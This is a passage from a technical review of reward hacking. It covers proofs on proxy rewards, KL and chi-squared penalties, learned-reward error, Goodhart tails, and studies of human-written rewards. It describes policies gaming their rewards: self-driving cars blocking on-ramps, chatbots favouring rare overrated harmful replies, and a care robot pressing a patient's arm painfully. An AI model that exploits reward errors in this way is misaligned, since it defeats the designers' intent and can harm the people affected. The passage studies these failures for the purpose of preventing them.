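Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, and the cleaning robot shows how strict it is. Suppose the proxy gives 0.99 for the kitchen instead of 1. Cleaning only the kitchen with probability 0.5 then earns a proxy reward of 0.495 and a true reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the attic with probability 0.497 earns 0.497 on both. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable, but choosing the worse policy loses only 0.003 of true reward. A robot that maximises this proxy cleans the whole house. Even under [1, 1, 0], a robot that maximises the proxy always cleans two rooms out of three.

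One remedy they suggest is to count a reversal only if the two policies' true returns differ by more than some amount ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a similar idea to errors in a simulation, but requires the gap to exceed ε in both the simulation and the real environment. For rewards, a simple calculation gives a comparable limit. If the proxy is never wrong by more than c at any step, its return is never wrong by more than c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no reversal can exceed that amount under both the proxy and the true reward. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 1 when γ is 0.99, so long tasks need more accurate rewards.

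This is reassuring only if the proxy is close to the true reward in every state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks what they want within it. Their own definition of hacking therefore starts from a reference policy that represents this behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is r, where r is above zero. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that oppose the true one, as well as mediocre policies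 that still do at least as well as the reference policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. When the team optimised the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps. This raised the average speed because highway traffic moved faster, but the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block ramps this way, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal this problem.

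The definition also applies to learned rewards. A reward model that is accurate on outputs like those in its training data is a correlated proxy with respect to the policy that produced those outputs. Distribution shift can still break the correlation later in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how well a new policy does by the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

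Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to state-action pairs have shifted from the reference policy's. Each pair has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

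The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can gain from the error only by going more often to places where the error is positive. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this gain to √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain above that limit must come from the true reward.

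Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 0.64. The error can then account for at most 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, of the proxy gain. If the proxy return has risen by 0.7 standard deviations, the true return has risen by at least (0.7 − 0.48)/0.8, or about 0.28. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1 and χ² to 4, the error can account for up to 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The lower bound is then (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss in true return.

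### A penalty on changes in the states visited

The bound suggests a training objective, which is to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The better the correlation, the lighter the penalty.

Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one compares the states that policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, the true reward reflects the patient's health and the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can choose almost the same actions as the reference policy, giving slightly less insulin at each step, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the true return. The two comparisons are equivalent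 for a chatbot that answers single prompts, because its reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next, but they can differ for a system that works through many steps.

Chi-squared divergence also rises much more steeply than KL divergence when a policy does something that was very unlikely under the reference policy. In the earlier example, a policy gives one of two replies 90% of the time. When the reference policy's chance of giving that reply falls from 50% to 1%, KL divergence grows about tenfold, while chi-squared divergence grows 125-fold, from 0.64 to 80.

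Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated environments. In addition to the traffic and glucose environments, they used a pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown levels, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the plants appear watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. Because exact visit frequencies are hard to compute, the team trained a second neural network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ. The table gives the median true return over five runs, where higher is better.

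| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

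Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in all five settings. The KL penalty on actions prevented disastrous results but brought essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The new penalty did better than KL in all five, though for the chatbot the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

These comparisons make every penalty in the table look better than it would in practice, because the team reported each one at the weight that gave the highest true return, which designers normally can't see. The formula for λ has the same problem, since it requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Designers could perhaps estimate that correlation by having people carefully judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but any error in those judgments would carry over into the estimate.

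The bound also doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, or that any improvement is possible. Staying close to the reference policy can mean giving up most of what a better reward would achieve. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above the −11.17 in the table. The approach also assumes a reference policy worth staying close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies settings where no high-performing reference policy is available.

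*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) extends the theory by measuring the harm from a proxy as the gap in true reward between a language model trained on the true reward and one trained on the proxy. It also gives a theoretical reason why combining several reward models reduces hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation definition. Its method trains a policy against all plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than against one fixed proxy. This protects against a wider range of errors, but someone still has to decide how much correlation to assume.

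## Proofs about what feedback data can guarantee

The hackability results compare a proxy with a known true reward. Designers who learn a reward from people don't have the true reward, so they usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts human choices. But other rewards may fit those choices equally well, and a reward model that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong about the few replies the trained policy ends up giving.

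### Different rewards behind the same feedback

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what designers could learn about a reward from unlimited feedback. If two rewards would lead people to give exactly the same feedback, designers can't tell them apart however much of it they collect, and the reward is only partially identifiable. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards produce the same trained policy.

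Two rewards can predict the same human choices but favor different behavior. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze, and people compare clips of equal length filmed inside the maze. Adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices as before. But the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never leaving. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and they compare clips of every length, including single steps and empty clips, their choices determine the reward of every step that can happen. But it is hard to imagine people judging whether one step is better than an empty clip.

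Comparisons of complete episodes leave more open. They cannot detect a change of this form, known as potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ assigns each state a number, which must be the same for all starting states and zero where the episode ends. Suppose a task takes two steps, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the halfway point and 0 at the start and finish. The first step gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The second loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the return is unchanged. The added terms cancel in the same way on every route, so the best policy stays the best. Someone who read the learned reward step by step might conclude that the designers disliked finishing the task, but a policy trained on it would still finish.

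If the same number is added to the reward of every reply a chatbot could give to a prompt, comparisons between those replies cannot detect it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that the added number doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty either. It can therefore be worth training a reward model on the differences between replies even when people give numerical ratings. For example, if raters mark every reply to an awkward prompt down by 2 points, the 2 points cancel in the differences. Lee and colleagues proved that neither fitting the differences nor fitting the ratings themselves is always better, because differences can also be harder to estimate precisely.

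Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people's mistakes make their comparisons more informative, because how often someone prefers A to B shows the size of the gap in reward. Someone who never erred would always pick the better option, however small the gap, so their choices would show only the order. Knowing the order isn't enough to choose well when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one reward gives three outcomes 0, 1 and 3 points and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, so both put the outcomes in the same order. A system can take the middle outcome for certain or toss a fair coin between the worst and the best, which is worth 1.5 points on average. It should toss the coin under the first reward and take the middle outcome under the second.

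The size of the gaps between rewards matters for language models too, because training with a KL penalty trades reward off against distance from the reference policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β. Skalse and colleagues caution that people's choices reveal the size of these gaps only if their mistakes closely follow the assumed formula.

### Learned rewards in a new environment

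Most of the feedback types that Skalse and colleagues studied contain enough information to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. These include expert demonstrations, although they leave the reward itself very uncertain.

That uncertainty matters when designers reuse the reward elsewhere. Suppose an expert driver takes a road that is clear half the time and blocked half the time. The reward might be 1 in either case, or 10 when the road is clear and −8 when it is blocked. Both average 1, so the expert drives the same way under either. In a city where that road is always blocked, taking it earns 1 under the first reward and −8 under the second. For rewards that depend on what happens after an action, Skalse and colleagues proved that feedback which depends only on the expected value of each action, as an expert's choices do, places essentially no limit on the learned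 reward wherever the new environment behaves differently.

Comparisons do better here because people can watch two clips, one with a clear road and one with a blocked road, and say which they prefer. But even unlimited comparisons provide no information about events that cannot happen in the training environment.

### Low average error and high regret

A reward model trained on finite data will also make errors. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* whether a small average error guarantees a good policy. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its data but the policy that maximises it has high regret.

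Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a prompt:

| | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 99% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right about A and off by 1 about B, so its mean error is 0.01. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives B and earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 0.6.

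A more accurate reward model would have prevented this. The policy can prefer B only if the model overrates B, underrates A, or does both, by a total of at least 0.6. Errors about A count 99 times as heavily in the average, so the smallest mean error that makes B look as good as A is 0.006, which comes from overrating B alone. If the mean error is below that, the policy is certain to choose A.

Fluri and colleagues proved the same in general. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure error as a fraction of the true reward's range and scale regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas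 Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D · L

J is the return, R is the true reward, and min D is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. In the example, with L set to 1, the condition requires a mean error below 0.0042. The exact limit is 0.006, so the condition is too strict by a factor of √2, and it can never be too strict by more than that.

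The limit is hard to meet because it shrinks with min D. If only one answer in a million were B, the exact limit would fall from 0.006 to 0.0000006. A language model can write far more than a million different replies to a prompt, and most of them will hardly ever appear in the data, so no realistic amount of training would bring the error low enough.

Designers normally have to accept some fixed error ε in a reward model, and Fluri and colleagues proved that for any such ε, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy with high regret uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then assign far too much reward to what that policy does and the correct reward to everything else, while its average error stays within ε.

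Collecting different data may not help. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. At least one of these policies gets no more than 1% of the data, however the designers spread it. Fluri and colleagues proved that in such cases no data distribution is safe. They think chatbots may fit the description, because a model can give a harmful answer in many styles. It could use a rare language to answer a question about building a bomb, or put a cat emoji in place of every space. Labellers will have penalised harmful answers in ordinary English, but they can't have seen every style.

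These results carry over to reward models trained on comparisons. If people compare pairs of answers drawn at random from the data in the table, only about 2% of pairs contain one A and one B. The reward model predicts the wrong winner in all of these pairs but gives the right probabilities for the other 98%. Liu and colleagues conclude in their statistical survey that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself guarantee good results. The error that matters is the reward model's error on the replies the policy chooses.

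### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Fluri and colleagues found that both halves of the result still hold under a KL penalty, even though the penalty is largest for replies that the reference policy would rarely write. If the data covers every reply and the error is small enough, penalised training ends with a better policy than the reference policy, provided there was room to improve under the same penalty. But in RLHF the data usually comes from the reference policy. In that case, if every prompt has at least one bad reply that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write, some reward model will fit the data well and still lead the penalised policy to high regret.

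The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A and B as often as they appear in the data, and β is 1. The trained policy then gives B about 1.5% of the time, up from 1%, so the penalty keeps B rare. But if B makes up only 0.1% of the data, the reward model can overrate it by 10 instead of 1 without increasing the mean error, and the trained policy then gives B 92% of the time.

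Making B ten times rarer raised the KL divergence of always choosing it only from 4.6 to 6.9, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of rarity. But the reward the model can wrongly assign to B, at the same average error, grows in direct proportion to rarity. Raising β to 2 would bring B's share down to about 10%, but for any fixed β, a reply can be rare enough that its wrongly assigned reward outweighs the penalty.

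In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They add a chi-squared penalty, based on the same divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training with a KL penalty alone can multiply a reply's probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to around 11, up to a constant factor.

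This makes it possible to prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data covers a policy worth imitating. Coverage is measured by C, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of that policy from the reference policy, so a higher C means worse coverage. C is 1 for the reference policy itself and 100 for a policy that always gives a reply the reference policy writes 1% of the time. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy falls short of the policy worth imitating by an amount that shrinks like √(C/n). Guaranteeing the same shortfall therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons when C is 100 as when C is 1.

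The guarantee is compatible with the negative results because it ensures only that the learned policy does nearly as well as policies the data covers. It does little to ensure that the method finds excellent replies that the reference policy almost never produces. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Still, the result suggests that some overoptimisation comes from how designers use their data, not only from gaps in the data.

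*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) likewise bounds regret using the reward model's remaining error and a coverage factor. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large if the labelled outputs don't cover a range of policies from the one the learned reward would produce to the one the true reward would produce. Since nobody knows the true reward, the paper uses the worst case over a set of plausible rewards.

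### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more extreme way for the KL penalty to fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the reference policy's replies have very large errors. The errors have a heavy tail if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare.

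Suppose the error has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. A policy matches the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives replies whose error exceeds 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If the policy instead gives replies with errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003. Going further into the tail can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. If the true reward has a light tail, its average hardly changes, because the policy so rarely departs from the reference policy.

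The trick fails when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), both of these policies would have a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues proved that gradually relaxing the KL penalty also raises the true reward without limit, provided that the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper gives an example of what happens without it. The errors in the example have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for mediocre replies and zero for very good or very bad ones. An extremely high score is then most likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large positive error, so selecting ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to that of the reference policy.

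Optimising a proxy too far can do nothing for the goal, or it can harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the tail of the error determines which happens. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting for an ever higher proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this happen faster. When the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even if the goal and the error are correlated.

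Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The chatbot texts' scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which suggests a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have raised average proxy reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

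This evidence is modest because the models were small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The scores also include the true reward, so their tail is only indirect evidence about the error's tail. Yet other researchers have measured overoptimisation in RLHF, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, and that replies with inflated scores tend to be bad in other ways.

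Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but the capped reward may not match what they want. For example, it would penalize a stock-trading agent about equally for moderate and enormous losses, when the agent should try harder to avoid the enormous ones.

### How often the bad case occurs

Fluri and colleagues count a data distribution as unsafe if even one reward model fits the data and leads to a bad policy, regardless of how likely training is to produce that model. In his summary, Fluri says that deep learning often does much better than worst-case analysis suggests. He leaves open how far reward models like this explain errors in practice, such as the harmful answers that some prompts get from chatbots.

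In the example with two answers, nothing in the data pushed the reward model to give B a reward of 1. A neural network trained on many replies resembling B would probably have rated it low, because networks generalise from similar cases. The proofs don't account for this generalisation and assume the model could give each rare reply any score.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have high proxy reward, little divergence and no true gain, but training might not find them. If the weight on the divergence penalty (β) is fixed, they expect that proxy reward and divergence would more likely rise together, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because once the proxy reward is large, the policy can increase it more by making its rare exploits more extreme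 than by improving its ordinary replies.

Good generalisation would reduce the number of errors in the reward model, but a policy needs to find only one that raises its reward. If there were a million rare styles of harmful answer and the reward model overrated one in 10,000 of them, the policy could still exploit 100. Whether training reaches any of them depends on which answers the policy tries and how hard it optimises, which these proofs don't cover.

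## Studies of the rewards that designers write

The proofs show that a proxy reward can mislead a system, but not how often people write misleading ones. Researchers have studied this by asking experts to write rewards for a small task and by checking published rewards for self-driving cars. Handwritten rewards are convenient to study because they are usually short formulas, so researchers can often work out which behaviour they favour without training a system.

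### Experts writing rewards for a known objective

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous one, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible.

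A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The designers could have used the objective itself as the reward, with 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

The team recruited 30 people at four US research universities who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research or passed a course on it. More than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus for producing one of the ten best agents. The first 12 people struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the team gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

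To judge the rewards separately from the algorithms, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward. They checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true objective did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that would fail at the task in some layouts even if a system maximised it perfectly.

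One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1 point) and worst to be both (−1). The participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 on most steps. An agent that leaves to eat will eventually have to walk back hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. If the corners are nine steps apart, the agent loses 9 points on the walk, as many as it would earn in 30 steps at the water.

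83% of the experts chose reward values by rating how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Partial credit for being merely hungry seems fair as a rating, but the agent can collect it on every step, much as the CoastRunners boat collected its targets.

The participants had only an hour to work on a toy problem, so the failure rate may not carry over to professional work. But their task was unusually easy, because they knew the exact objective and could have copied it as the reward. Yet 97% wrote a different one to guide the agent's learning, for instance by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

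### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by this kind of trial and error. The method assumes that if an agent does well, the reward it was trained on is good. The team tested whether a reward's success also depends on the algorithm.

They took 5,196 rewards for the game and trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, under different settings. The score was the number of training steps, out of 400,000, that the agent spent without hunger. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

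This was part of a wider pattern. The team ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the team changed the discount factor or the learning rate, tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. When it switched between four algorithms, using 107 rewards that the experts had written, tau was between −0.08 and 0.25. One of those rewards scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was smaller but did not disappear when the team repeated that comparison 30 times.

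The score counts every step of training, so it measures how quickly an agent learns as well as what it learns. A reward can favour the right policy and still score badly because the algorithm takes too long to find it, so the low correlations don't show that most of these rewards misstated the objective. But the correlations show that a good training run is weak evidence about the reward, since the same reward might have failed with another discount factor.

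Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another to help the algorithm learn it. Designers could then change the second as often as they liked and still judge the result by the first.

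### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no agreed formula for success, so designers have to decide what counts as well as how to reward it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and examined 10 of them closely, usually by writing to the researchers. They proposed eight checks, five of which gave countable results:

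| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving rather than an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank staying parked above crashing halfway? | No in 7 of 9 |
| Does it demand safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old? | No in 9 of 9 |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
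| Does the paper fully specify the task? | No in 9 of 10 |

The other checks look for loopholes, missing outcomes and outcomes that the reward counts twice.

Some of the papers rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane or overtaking, and one penalised lane changes. These incentives usually match good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the 10 papers the team examined closely, 8 clearly rewarded a way of driving, and none of these discussed any guarantee that the reward would leave the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

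The check against drunk drivers works by finding how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. Driving and parking are equally good when the chance p of completing the trip satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. Since the crashed trip covers 5 km, this reward accepts one collision every 55 km. To accept only one collision per million kilometres, the designers would have to set the crash at about −1,000,000. Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

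A designer might object that a severe penalty would teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent's driving improves.

A perfect driver would complete the trip safely as long as doing so earns more than crashing or staying parked, so these results don't mean that the trained cars would choose to crash. The fault matters because training produces imperfect drivers, and for them the reward determines whether a risky trip scores higher than no trip.

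The review found no loopholes as spectacular as the one in CoastRunners. Knox and colleagues think this is because designers had caught such behaviour by trial and error and changed the reward. If so, trial and error removes the faults that are easy to see in a simulator and leaves those that show up elsewhere. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still giving too little attention to designing rewards.

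### Helping or replacing the designer

Designers can find errors in a reward before training by comparing its ranking of some example behaviours with a person's. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a score based on Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

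The driving example can be extended with a fourth option that has a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Their preferences match the reward's ranking on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. All pairs count equally, so accepting a 10% risk of a crash lowers the score no more than a trivial mistake would.

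The team showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and asked which one better matched an expert's ranking of 12 clips. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw the score, they picked it 93% of the time.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The six who could see the score produced rewards whose agents landed on the target pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who couldn't. Participants in both groups changed the weights more than 40 times on average. The groups were tiny, but both studies suggest that experts struggle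 to tell what a reward favours by reading it. The score depends on reliable rankings, which these studies supplied.

Language models can now write rewards too. Typically, the model writes several rewards as short programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

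Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated how natural their behaviour looked. On one set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters found all 9 unnatural, with the robots flailing as they walked and crawled. The researchers then programmed two robots by hand, one to hop while facing backwards and one to rock in place, and both earned about as much of the benchmark reward. Because these two robots had not been trained, much of the fault appears to lie in the benchmark reward itself. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well on the benchmark reward for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

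Only two people rated the results, and both worked on the paper, but most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a normal walk. Automating the search for a reward produces many more candidates, but someone still has to supply the standard for choosing among them.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write flawed rewards, a system might do better not to take those rewards literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating a reward written for particular training settings as evidence of what the designer wants. The system infers which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one for those settings.

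They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be the weights that the designer wrote, w\* the true weights and M the training world. The probability of writing w is

P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here ξ is a path that the robot takes in M when it follows the written reward, φ(ξ) lists the path's features, and w\* · φ(ξ) is the path's true return. Under the formula, designers are more likely to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world, and β measures how reliably they do so. If β is zero, they choose rewards at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose one of the best rewards for that world.

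Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w\*, M) · P(w\*)

The last term is the prior, which is what the robot believed before it saw the written reward.

Suppose a robot can reach its target over six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Each dirt square costs 1 point, and the robot doesn't know whether a grass square costs 1 or 2. The designer can write one of two rewards, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. If grass costs 2, the dirt route has a true return of −6 and the grass route −8. With β = 1, the designer writes the dirt-route reward with probability

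e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88

If the penalty for grass is 1, the grass route has a return of −4 and the same probability falls to 0.12. A robot that started with even odds and received the dirt-route reward should assign a probability of 0.88 to a grass penalty of 2.

Now suppose that the world also contains lava, which the designer never encountered and left at 0 in the written reward. The robot considers three true values for a square of lava, −10, 0 and 10, and gives each a probability of one third. The training world has no lava, so the true return of each reward the designer could have written doesn't depend on which lava value is right. The likelihood is therefore the same for all three values, and each still has a probability of one third after the update, even though the written reward was informative about grass.

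After deployment, the robot can reach its target by crossing two squares of dirt and two of lava, or by going round over eight squares of dirt:

| True value of a lava square | Return going straight | Return going round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally goes straight through the lava, and so does one that maximises the average over the three candidate rewards, because averaging discards the uncertainty. A risk-averse robot compares the routes by their worst cases and goes around the lava.

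This caution can reduce the robot's reward. If each square of lava were worth 10 points, going around the lava would earn 26 fewer points than crossing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

Planning for the worst case also raises a technical problem, because adding a constant to a reward can change the robot's decision. Suppose one candidate reward gives two routes 5 and 6 points and another gives them 4 and 0. The worst cases are 4 and 0, so the robot takes the first route. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change which route scores higher under it, but the worst cases become 5 and 6 and the robot takes the second route. The robot therefore has to measure every candidate from a common reference point. In the team's preliminary tests, the best reference point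 was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in the training world.

### Experiments with unforeseen lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The team compared how often robots entered lava when they used inverse reward design and when they followed the written reward literally.

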